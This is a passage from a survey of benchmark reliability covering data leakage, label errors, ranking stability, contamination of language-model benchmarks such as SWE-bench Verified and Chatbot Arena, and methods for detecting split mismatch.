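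Sawatphol and colleagues tested five systems. CharNGram compares how often short sequences of characters occur in the two texts. PPM measures how well a compression model built from one text predicts the other. LUAR and O2D2 are neural networks. The fifth, the topic-fit model, depends on topics by design. It compares what is left of the texts after masking the most frequent words, which are mostly grammatical. In "The dogs and cats are running in the garden", only "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden" remain. If HITS removes topical overlap, this model's performance should drop the most.

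| System | Score, random sets | Score, HITS set | Average rank, random sets | Average rank, HITS set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CharNGram | 0.927 | 0.926 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| PPM | 0.926 | 0.913 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| LUAR | 0.889 | 0.887 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Topic-fit | 0.874 | 0.852 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| O2D2 | 0.671 | 0.648 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The scores are averages of four metrics. As expected, the topic-fit model lost 2.2 points on the HITS set, and CharNGram lost almost nothing. PPM lost 1.3 points, a statistically significant drop, which suggests that it relies somewhat on topic.

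To measure stability, Sawatphol and colleagues ranked the systems on each of the ten test groups and calculated Spearman's rho between every pair of rankings. The mean was 0.92 for the HITS set and 0.86 for the random sets, which ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. When two rankings of five systems differ only by a swap of two neighbours, rho is 0.9 instead of 1. On average, two rankings therefore differed by the equivalent of about 0.8 swaps with HITS and 1.4 with the random sets.

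A developer choosing between PPM and CharNGram with only one random set might have picked either, because PPM had the better average rank in two of the five sets, CharNGram did in two, and they tied in one. But on the HITS set, CharNGram was more clearly ahead.

The evidence that HITS makes rankings more reliable is still weak. O2D2 came last in every test group, probably because the reduced datasets were too small for it. A system that always comes last raises the rank correlation, so rho would average 0.5 even if the other four systems were in random order.

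Most of the added stability is also near the bottom of the table. The variation in each system's rank implies that about four fifths of the improvement in the overall score comes from LUAR and the topic-fit model. HITS mainly steadied the rank of the topic-fit model, which its designers had built to fail. That model sometimes came third in the random sets but always came fourth in the HITS set. The ranks of CharNGram and PPM varied only slightly less than before.

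The ranking's stability does not consistently track topic similarity either. As the number of fandoms in the HITS set rose from 50 to 100, their average similarity rose from 0.77 to 0.80, while rho moved between 0.88 and 0.93 before falling to 0.84 at 100 fandoms. The set of 100 had less similar topics than the random sets of 70 (0.80 against 0.84), yet its ranking was slightly less stable. The method of comparing topics also matters. When Sawatphol and colleagues replaced Sentence-BERT with two older techniques, rho fell to 0.78 and 0.65, lower than when fandoms were chosen at random. They recommend tuning the number of topics for each dataset, but anyone who picks the number that gives the most stable ranking will tend to overestimate that ranking's stability.

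HITS didn't remove the topic-fit model's advantage over guessing, either. The model's AUC was 0.950 on the HITS set, compared with 0.961 on the random sets. A lot of topical overlap may have remained, or authors may use the same favourite nouns and verbs across fandoms.

Sawatphol and colleagues turned the two kinds of dataset into a benchmark called RAVEN, which includes a "topic shortcut test". A developer trains and tests a system on both the random and the HITS versions, averages the scores for each, and takes the difference. A large difference suggests that the system relies on topic. In the table, the difference is 0.001 for CharNGram and, as expected, larger for the topic-fit model, at 0.022. The difference for O2D2 is 0.023, but this could easily be noise, because its scores varied by 0.06 to 0.08 between test groups. The test therefore needs error bars. It also needs the scores themselves,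 since a system that guesses on both versions has a difference of zero.

### Leaks and label errors in other fields

The study's central idea, that overlap between training and test data is a matter of degree, has since appeared in chemistry. The MassSpecGym benchmark tests how well systems identify molecules from mass spectra, the patterns that a laboratory instrument records when it breaks molecules apart. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) points out that a split can keep every test molecule out of the training data but still leave many of its close relatives there, just as a topic-disjoint split can put "Star Wars" in training and "The Clone Wars" in the test set. The paper audited 26 papers that reported results in the benchmark's first year and found evaluation problems in at least 17, including leakage, shortcut learning and programming errors.

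Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports on an audit of 51 datasets. The audit found that many of the most widely used benchmarks have flaws, including conflicting labels and leakage between training and test data, that can change which algorithms appear to work best.

LIT-PCBA, a benchmark for finding molecules that act on a given protein, is an extreme case. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) describes a program that beat leading models by exploiting the leaks, without any learning. Such a program would be useless for finding new kinds of drugs, the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

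Leakage is especially harmful to rankings when only some systems have trained on the leaked test cases. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) examined systems that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. On two benchmarks, the highest reported accuracies came from systems whose training data included more than 90% of the test cases. The audit found no such overlap for systems trained on other material, although it could only detect overlap where the training data had case identifiers. These results don't prove that leakage put the leading systems ahead, because slides from the same archive are also legitimately useful for training.

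That audit also describes how honest reporting can lower a system's rank. SlideChat's developers acknowledged the overlap and reported 60.1% on a filtered test set, while the developers of several later systems reported results on the unfiltered set. A table that lists these figures together doesn't compare the systems on the same task.

Label errors raise a similar question. The BIRD benchmark tests how well systems translate ordinary-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. It has a public development set of 1,534 questions and a hidden test set that determines the official ranking. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 37% of the reference answers in the development set are wrong. Some of these errors remained after an expert review. Of the 68 errors they found in a random sample of 200 questions, 47 were still there after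 BIRD's organisers released a corrected version.

Wrong labels need not change a ranking, as a simple case shows. If 37% of the reference answers are wrong, a system's score is

0.63a + 0.37m,

where a is its accuracy on the correctly labelled questions and m is how often it matches a wrong reference answer. Suppose two systems have accuracies of 80% and 78%. If m is the same for both, the better system still leads, but by 1.3 points instead of 2. If the weaker system matches the wrong answers 4 points more often, perhaps because it has learned the annotators' habits from the training data, it moves ahead by 0.2 points.

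Zhou and colleagues estimated how large a lead must be to survive corrections. Correcting one answer can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/1,534, when one system gains the item and the other loses it. If correcting each of 564 wrong answers changed the gap by that much in a random direction, the standard deviation of the total change would be 2√564/1,534, or 3.1 points. At 95% confidence, a lead would have to exceed 5.1 points. The top system didn't lead any of the next 20 by that much.

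They then compared the development and hidden test rankings of the 30 systems with the best hidden test scores. Kendall's tau was 0.664, so the two rankings put about 83% of the pairs of systems in the same order. Their noise model predicts a tau of only 0.41, or agreement on about 70% of the pairs, if the hidden test set has clean labels. They suggest that the two sets may contain similar errors, which would raise the scores of the same systems on both.

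Zhou and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that their model overstates the noise, which seems at least as likely. When two systems give the same answer to a mislabelled question, correcting the label doesn't change the gap between them. If corrections changed the gap on only a fifth of the mislabelled questions, the standard deviation would be 1.4 points, and a lead of 2.3 points would be enough. The two rankings may agree simply because some systems are better than others.

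Shared skill and shared artefacts both make two rankings agree, so we can't use tau to distinguish them. An earlier audit by Jin and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. In that audit, correcting the labels moved systems by up to nine places.

### Rankings that survived a new test set

The most reassuring evidence comes from image classification. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11–14%, as mentioned in the previous section, but the systems that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

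They also built easier versions of the test set from images that human annotators had more often matched to the label. On one of these, the 12 leading systems scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than on the original test set in top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as right if the correct label is among a system's five best guesses. The new ranking differed from the old one by four swaps between neighbours, which gives a tau of 0.88. In each swap, the two systems had been at most 0.1 points apart on the original test set. Differences that small are well within sampling error, so there is no sign that the new images favoured particular systems.

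Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern more widely in *Accuracy on the Line*. They tested many models on data like their training data and on data from a different distribution, and plotted one accuracy against the other. The tests included variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and photographs of wild animals. In most cases, the models lay close to a rising line, whatever their architecture, training set size or training duration. Accuracy was usually lower on the data from the different distribution, but a model that scored higher on one test normally scored higher on the other.

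Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the data much more in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, using noisy images from the web, and trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The architectures ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier ones by about as much as it had there.

Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. Rankings replicate from one dataset to another "to a surprising degree", although accuracies do not, even when the datasets are similar. Rankings on the tiny images of CIFAR-10 largely agree with those on ImageNet, which carry over to many other datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. On this view, the comparison between two systems can be sound even though critics are right that a score of 90% is a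 poor guide to how a system will perform elsewhere.

These results concern the broad order of systems that often differ by many points. A contest may be decided by a tenth of a point, and even a nearly perfect linear relationship between old and new scores may give little help in choosing between first and second place. Suppose accuracy on a new test follows a line with a slope of 1, with each system typically deviating from it by 1 point. Two systems that are 5 points apart on the old test will almost never swap places. Two that are 1 point apart will swap about 24% of the time, and two that are half a point apart about 36%. If all the systems' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the correlation between the tests is 0.995. Among leaders whose scores have a standard deviation of half a point, it is only 0.45.

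Leaderboards based on votes can also have a stable overall order but a fragile first place. People compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one, and a statistical model turns the votes into a ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three well-chosen votes out of 57,477 was enough to change the top model, while up to 30 random changes barely affected Kendall's tau. A ranking's stability under random changes is therefore weak evidence that it can withstand deliberate manipulation.

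According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes that today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. One reason is that language models are trained on different and mostly unknown data. Another is that many leaderboards now combine very different tasks, and adding weak models to some of these leaderboards can change the order of the strongest models.

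Suppose a leaderboard averages each system's rank over three tasks. A beats B on the first two tasks and loses on the third, so A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67. Then two weaker systems enter, ranking below both A and B on the first two tasks but between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task, and its average rank becomes 2. B's stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging accuracies instead of ranks avoids this, because a system's accuracy doesn't depend on which other systems enter.

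### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues themselves found weaker correlations on some artificially corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital not in the training data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) later reported cases where the relation reversed, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data had lower accuracy on unfamiliar data. They argue that earlier studies could have missed such cases because of the models they compared. Models trained in the standard way tend to pick up the same features, so comparing them shows little about how models that use other features would perform.

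Sanyal and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, identified conditions that can reverse a ranking. If some training labels are wrong and the inputs have many features irrelevant to the task, a model can fit the wrong labels by using those features. This may do little harm on familiar data but a lot when the irrelevant features change. They also found that shortcuts can have a similar effect, and that more data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help.

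ImageNet rankings also carry over less well to other datasets when the models learn from captioned images. *LOVM* (2023) tried to predict which of these models would do best on a given dataset. Its baseline ranked the models by ImageNet accuracy, which gives the same order for every dataset, so it missed how the true ranking changed between datasets.

The simplest account of these results extends the earlier split of a score into skill and artefact gain. Suppose system i's accuracy on topic t is

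s_i + r_i·g_t − h_t,

where s_i is its skill, r_i is how heavily it relies on a shortcut, g_t is how much the shortcut helps on that topic, and h_t is how hard the topic is. If G is the average of g_t over the test set, A leads B by

(s_A − s_B) + (r_A − r_B)·G.

Difficulty doesn't affect the lead, because it lowers both systems' scores equally. If new topics change G to G′, the lead changes by (r_A − r_B)·(G′ − G). This change is zero when the two systems rely on the shortcut equally, however far their scores fall. Otherwise, the order reverses if the change more than cancels the lead.

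In the following example, systems that rely on the shortcut gain 6 points from it on the old topics. The new topics are 5 points harder for every system, and on them the shortcut either no longer helps or leads those systems to wrong answers.

| System | Skill | Reliance | Old topics | New topics, shortcut useless | New topics, shortcut costs 6 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 78 | 1 | 84 | 73 | 67 |
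| Q | 76 | 1 | 82 | 71 | 65 |
| R | 77 | 0 | 77 | 72 | 72 |

P's score falls by 17 points, but P stays 2 points ahead of Q throughout. R comes last on the old topics and first in the final column. The ranking of the three systems matches their skill only on topics where the shortcut is useless. A test on which the shortcut misleads penalises P too heavily, so a system that takes the lead on new topics isn't necessarily the most skilled.

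The condition fits most of the evidence. The architectures in the ImageNet studies learned from the same images by similar methods, so they probably relied on much the same regularities. The topic-fit model relied on topic more than CharNGram did, and its score fell further when HITS reduced the overlap, but their scores were too far apart for the order to change. DistilBERT's fall from first to last on ISOT also fits, if Verma is right about its cause. But none of these studies measured reliance directly, and it is easy to infer reliance from a reversal after the fact.

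Differences in skill can produce the same pattern. If A has learned more about politics than B, adding sport articles will lower A's score more than B's, even if neither model uses a shortcut. To tell the two causes apart, researchers need to vary the shortcut while keeping the topics the same.

Whether a ranking holds also depends on whether the systems are retrained. Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every architecture on the new dataset, so each could learn any shortcuts in it. Their result supports choosing an architecture by its ImageNet rank and then training it on one's own data. It gives much less support for using a leaderboard's top trained system unchanged on new topics, which Verma's topic-disjoint test simulated.

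When all models rely equally on a shortcut, their ranking stays the same even though the benchmark is flawed. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) makes a related point about public datasets for classifying brain tumours from MRI scans. It measures each model's accuracy on the official test set, then again after removing the images that duplicate training images. A difference near zero means the duplicates didn't inflate the score, but people routinely misread it as evidence that the benchmark was sound. The remaining images may still share a source or style with the training data, as the articles in ISOT did after Verma had removed the duplicates. The audit therefore also tests every model on a separate collection of scans, after removing any image that appears in the training data.

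## Language models and agents whose training data are unknown

In the Eedi contest, everyone received the same training questions, so entrants could count the misconceptions that had no training example. Each developer of large language models assembles its own training data and usually keeps it secret. The models are tested on the same benchmark questions but trained on different data, so in effect each model has its own split. A test topic may appear on millions of pages in one model's training data and hardly at all in another's.

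Suppose model A scores 80% on subjects its training data covered well and model B scores 82%, and each scores 10 points lower on subjects its data hardly covered. A's data covered law well but hardly covered medicine, and B's data covered medicine well but hardly covered law. On a test with 60% law questions and 40% medical questions, A scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 = 76, and B scores 0.6 × 72 + 0.4 × 82 = 76. If both models' training data had covered the two subjects equally well, B would have led by 2 points. If the test instead had 70% law questions and 30% medical questions, A would lead by 2 points.

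A law firm that will use the model as it is should still choose A, but a company that will first train the model on its own documents has more reason to choose B. Outsiders can't tell how much of a score comes from coverage, because they don't know what either model was trained on.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied a broad form of this problem in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training. This differs from training on the test data, because a developer can give a model plenty of practice at four-option questions without using any from the benchmark. Some developers add question-and-answer data to the pretraining text. Others try several mixtures of text and keep the one that leads to the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo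 and colleagues consider these practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

To measure its effect, they tested 56 base models, which are language models before the fine-tuning that turns them into chat assistants. They used two benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems in words). They compared models from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention such practices at about that time. Newer models also tend to use more computing power, so they fitted the equation

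accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·new.

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computing power used in training, and c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. "New" is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal computing power. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data before testing them again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ became small and statistically insignificant on both benchmarks.

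Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models. The copies beat the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. The difference disappeared when they fine-tuned both groups further.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual method compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each answer. Newer models had no significant advantage with this method. When the prompt instead listed four options, as MMLU does, newer models had a large advantage on the same questions. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored it by the probability of each answer's text. Memorised test questions should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably just better at multiple choice.

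The GSM8K result is harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems improves a model's mathematical ability as well as its familiarity with the format. If newer models had really been better at mathematics because of better training data, this additional training would have helped the older models catch up in the same way. The experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage came from task-relevant data, but not that the advantage was illusory.

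Fine-tuning the models equally changed their rank by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K (at most 21) and 4.8 places on MMLU (at most 16). Shuffling 56 models at random would move them by about 19 places on average, so the models kept much of their original order.

### Giving every model the same training first

If the fine-tuning removes differences in preparation, rankings on different benchmarks should agree more closely afterwards. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They fine-tuned every model separately on each benchmark's training set, at three learning rates, and kept the version that did best on validation data. They then ranked the resulting 1,464 fine-tuned models on the test sets.

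The fine-tuning raised the average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of model pairs they put in the same order rose from 76% to 88% on average. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest outlier, the question-answering benchmark NQ-Open, went from an average tau of 0.23 with the others to 0.74. Even benchmarks for the same skill had often disagreed before the fine-tuning. The tau between the two mathematics benchmarks, for example, rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

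To check whether the fine-tuning itself makes the models' results alike, Zhang and colleagues ranked the models by their perplexity before this fine-tuning, using text published in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. For base models, this ranking had an average tau of 0.78 with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning. The order therefore largely existed before fine-tuning, and unequal preparation had hidden it. For models that their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions, tau was only 0.51.

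The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and large models usually beat small ones on any benchmark. That can't explain the increase in agreement, since both kinds of test used the same models, but it makes a tau of 0.76 less informative about models with similar scores. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve.

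The method measures how good a model can become at a task, which matters most to people who plan to train it further. People who will use a chatbot as it is still need to know how it performs without further training. The method is also expensive and needs a training set for each benchmark, which many newer benchmarks lack. Some companies don't easily allow outsiders to fine-tune their models, so the method is hard to apply to many of the top models on public leaderboards.

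Equal training could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. If organisers tune every model before testing, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. This fits the finding that newer models gained little from the extra fine-tuning, since developers have less reason to prepare a model for a task if every model will get the same preparation.

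### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed test set. Visitors type any prompt they like, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In principle this makes the benchmark hard to prepare for, but companies can collect the prompts their models answer.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about two million of these comparisons. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. One reason is that the Arena showed some companies' models far more often. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, against 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Companies that host their own models also see every prompt those models receive, while companies that use a third-party host may get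 only a fraction.

Developers also get more prompts by testing unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. When they tested private variants themselves, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

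Last month's prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. The mix of topics is also unusual. A released sample of 33,000 conversations had dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

To see how much Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They tested the three resulting models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. Another language model judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B.

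| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, a relative gain of 112%, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the Arena. But MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can learn to write more helpful answers without getting better at those. Chat prompts from another source would have been a better test.

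LMArena, which runs the Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts with no human votes, so the 112% does not measure scores on the Arena itself. This objection is fair. Although Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's rankings, such a correlation may weaken once developers train for one of the two.

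The reply also puts the open models' share of the data at 40.9%, not the paper's 8.8%. Most of the difference comes from definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models gives 38.6%.

They also disagree about private testing. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena answers that this figure depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and puts the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It adds that fresh votes soon remove the bias, that any company may test privately, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The last argument is reasonable if the variants really differ in quality, though the winner is the best for the Arena's mix of prompts, not necessarily for others. Simon Willison, a software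 developer, complained on his blog that the Arena's first public response did not address companies choosing which score to publish. In its longer reply, LMArena promised to mark a company's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel.

The Arena's topics also change over time. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024 and fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. The Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a single strength π_i and assumes that it beats model j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). This works only if the mix of prompts stays much the same or all the models keep competing.

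For example, suppose a model beats a rival on 60% of English prompts and 30% of others. If 80% of prompts are in English, it wins 54% of the time and ranks above the rival. If the English share falls to 55%, it wins 46.5% of the time and ranks below. But if the Arena stops showing the model before the share falls, its old wins still count and it stays above the rival. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost disappeared from the comparisons, though the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation with four models, withdrawing one halfway through a change of tasks altered the final ranking. LMArena has said it will mark retired models clearly, which would alert readers to old scores without updating those scores.

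### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which illustrated the winner's curse in the section on repeated submissions, has the opposite problem. Its tasks never change, and a few sources supply most of them. Each of the 500 tasks gives a model a real bug report and the code of an open-source Python project, and the project's own tests check the fix. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that nearly half the tasks come from the web framework Django. Of the 12 projects, the five with the most tasks supply over 80% of the total, and the five with the fewest supply about 8%. By the formula in the previous section, this distribution is equivalent to about four equally common topics.

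A developer who improves a system by 10 points on Django alone therefore raises its overall score by nearly 5 points. The same improvement on all five of the smallest projects adds only 0.8 points. Django's code, conventions and past bug reports are public, so a developer can include them in the training data. A developer can also tune the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and controls how it searches the code. Brand and Denain note that a custom scaffold raised one model's score from 62.3% to 70.2%, and they warn that scaffolds built for this benchmark may not work as well elsewhere. A system's familiarity with Django would be of little use to a company with private code in another language.

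OpenAI, which had created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 5–10% that Brand and Denain had estimated eight months earlier. Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. One rejected correct fixes that didn't include a function called `get_annotation`.

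The second reason is exposure during training. OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

The two faults make each other worse. A model whose training data included the original fix may produce an arbitrary function name that a good programmer couldn't guess. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best published score had risen by only 6 points in the previous six months. OpenAI concludes that higher scores increasingly reflect how much a model was exposed to the benchmark in training.

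This is good evidence that the scores are inflated, but weaker evidence that the ranking is wrong, because exposure to the tasks may have helped all the models about equally. OpenAI didn't estimate how many tasks each model had seen, so its results can't be used to correct the ranking.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place, but withdrew that recommendation too in July 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that an audit had found about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks to be broken, and that the top score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

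### Five phrases that matched only the test set

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task, often with rules and word lists its developer wrote by hand. These rules and lists can also contain information about the test set, even if the model has never seen it. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) reports a case of this in Lee's own work.

Lee's agent answers business questions from a company's database. Some questions are ambiguous, and the agent should respond by asking what the user means. It recognises these questions by looking up phrases in a hand-written lexicon. Lee built a benchmark of 400 tasks and put 80 of them in the test set, keeping all versions of a question in the same part of the split.

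While checking some inconsistent labels, Lee found five phrases in the lexicon that did not appear in the development questions, the validation questions or the definitions of the company's business terms. The phrases matched 16 test questions, which were all the ambiguous ones in the test set. Lee concluded that the phrases could only have come from the test set. Those 16 questions make up 20% of the test, and the agent eventually led a larger model by 23.7 points, so the phrases could have had a large effect on the result.

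Lee removed the phrases before running the agent on the test set, predicted in writing that its score would fall relative to validation, and added an automatic check that fails if any phrase again matches only test questions. Removing the phrases did not change the lexicon's output on the development and validation questions. Lee also replaced an example in one competing system's prompt because it appeared only in the test set.

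Even so, Lee doesn't claim that the test set was unseen. The five phrases prove that its content had reached the developer. That content may also have influenced decisions that deleting the phrases can't undo, such as which mechanisms to build. Lee calls the result "a single frozen evaluation with disclosed prior exposure".

Another weakness is that the 16 ambiguous test questions were variations on only two templates. When Lee resampled whole groups of related questions instead of individual questions, the confidence interval for the agent's lead widened to include zero.

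### Why exposure to one split is hard to detect

Lee could search a lexicon, but outsiders can't search the training data of most language models. They have to infer from a model's behaviour whether its developer trained it on a benchmark, and on which part, because using the training split is usually legitimate but using the test split is not. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tried three detection methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct.

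The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, compares a suspect set of texts with a reference set that the model was certainly not trained on. It calculates several measures for each text, such as perplexity, combines them into one score, and runs a statistical test on the scores. If the suspect texts score significantly more like training data than the reference texts do, the method classifies the suspect set as training data. The method requires both sets to come from the same distribution.

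Using a benchmark's test part as the reference set for its training part can produce a false alarm if the two parts differ even slightly. Suppose the training questions are slightly simpler, so that a model's average error in predicting their words is 2.0, against 2.1 for the test questions, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. With 1,000 questions in each part, the standard error of the difference is 0.022. The gap of 0.1 is 4.5 standard errors, which would count as near-certain proof of training under this method even if the model had seen neither part. Blind classifiers could exploit the same kind of difference on WikiMIA.

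Zarzecki and colleagues observed such false alarms with three sizes of OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Its developers had used the training part of GSM8K, but neither part of MMLU or of DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The table shows how many of the three models each method flagged.

| Part of benchmark | Used in training? | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC |
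| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, training | yes | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| GSM8K, test | no | 0 | too few items | 2 |
| MMLU, training | no | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| MMLU, test | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DROP, training | no | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| DROP, test | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |

LLM Dataset Inference flagged every training part, whether or not the models had trained on it. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the parts differ in difficulty, style or construction, though they didn't measure those differences directly. The method worked much better on large text collections with closely matched parts, giving 28 correct results out of 32.

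Post-Hoc Dataset Inference trains a small language model to write a reference set, so it doesn't need a natural one. In the table it has no false alarms, but it missed two of the three models that had trained on GSM8K. A benchmark has too little text to train a good imitator. With 2,000 documents, a classifier given only the text distinguished real passages from imitations with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.90, and this difference hid any sign of training. With far more text, the AUC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method's correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

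The third method, CoDeC, puts another item from the same dataset in front of each item. The added item usually improves a model's predictions on an unfamiliar kind of text, so if it often makes them worse, the model has probably seen similar data before. CoDeC therefore tests a model's familiarity with a dataset as a whole. It gave nearly identical scores to the training and test parts of the same collection, and on GSM8K it flagged the test part more often than the training part.

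Zarzecki and colleagues also tried two of the methods on commercial models with undisclosed training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the training part of GSM8K for every model family except Google's Gemma 3, so the researchers infer that Google probably hadn't used that data. But the same method had missed the training part of a medical benchmark, MedQA, for every medical model they tested, so a negative result is weak evidence that a developer left a benchmark out of its training data.

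## How to detect an exploitable split or an exploiting entry

An organiser who holds both parts of a split can compare them directly without using any labels, whereas anyone auditing a commercial language model has to guess at its training data. Kaggle entrants often make this comparison with the items a host has released, using a method called adversarial validation.

### Training a classifier to tell the parts apart

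Qian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Remove the real labels. Label every training item 0 and every test item 1.
2. Train a classifier to predict these new labels. With five-fold cross-validation, each item gets its score from a classifier that did not train on it.
3. Calculate the AUC. If it is near 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish training items from test items. If it is near 1, it nearly always can.

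It then helps to inspect the features the classifier relied on most. In the newspaper example, a classifier for the topic-disjoint split would give heavy weight to words such as "hospital" and "patients". For the split by date, the top words might be the names of politicians who took office in the final year. Kaggle entrants look for such features to avoid a sudden change in leaderboard rank, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

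Statisticians call this a classifier two-sample test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) takes equal numbers of items from each part and measures the classifier's accuracy. If both parts come from the same distribution, each prediction has a 50% chance of being right, so accuracy on 400 held-out items has a standard error of 2.5 points and exceeds 54% only about one time in twenty. When the parts differ in size, a classifier can score above 50% by always picking the larger part, so AUC is the better measure.

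A permutation test gives a p-value for any measure of difference. It shuffles the "training" and "test" labels at random, recalculates the measure, and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of all results, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

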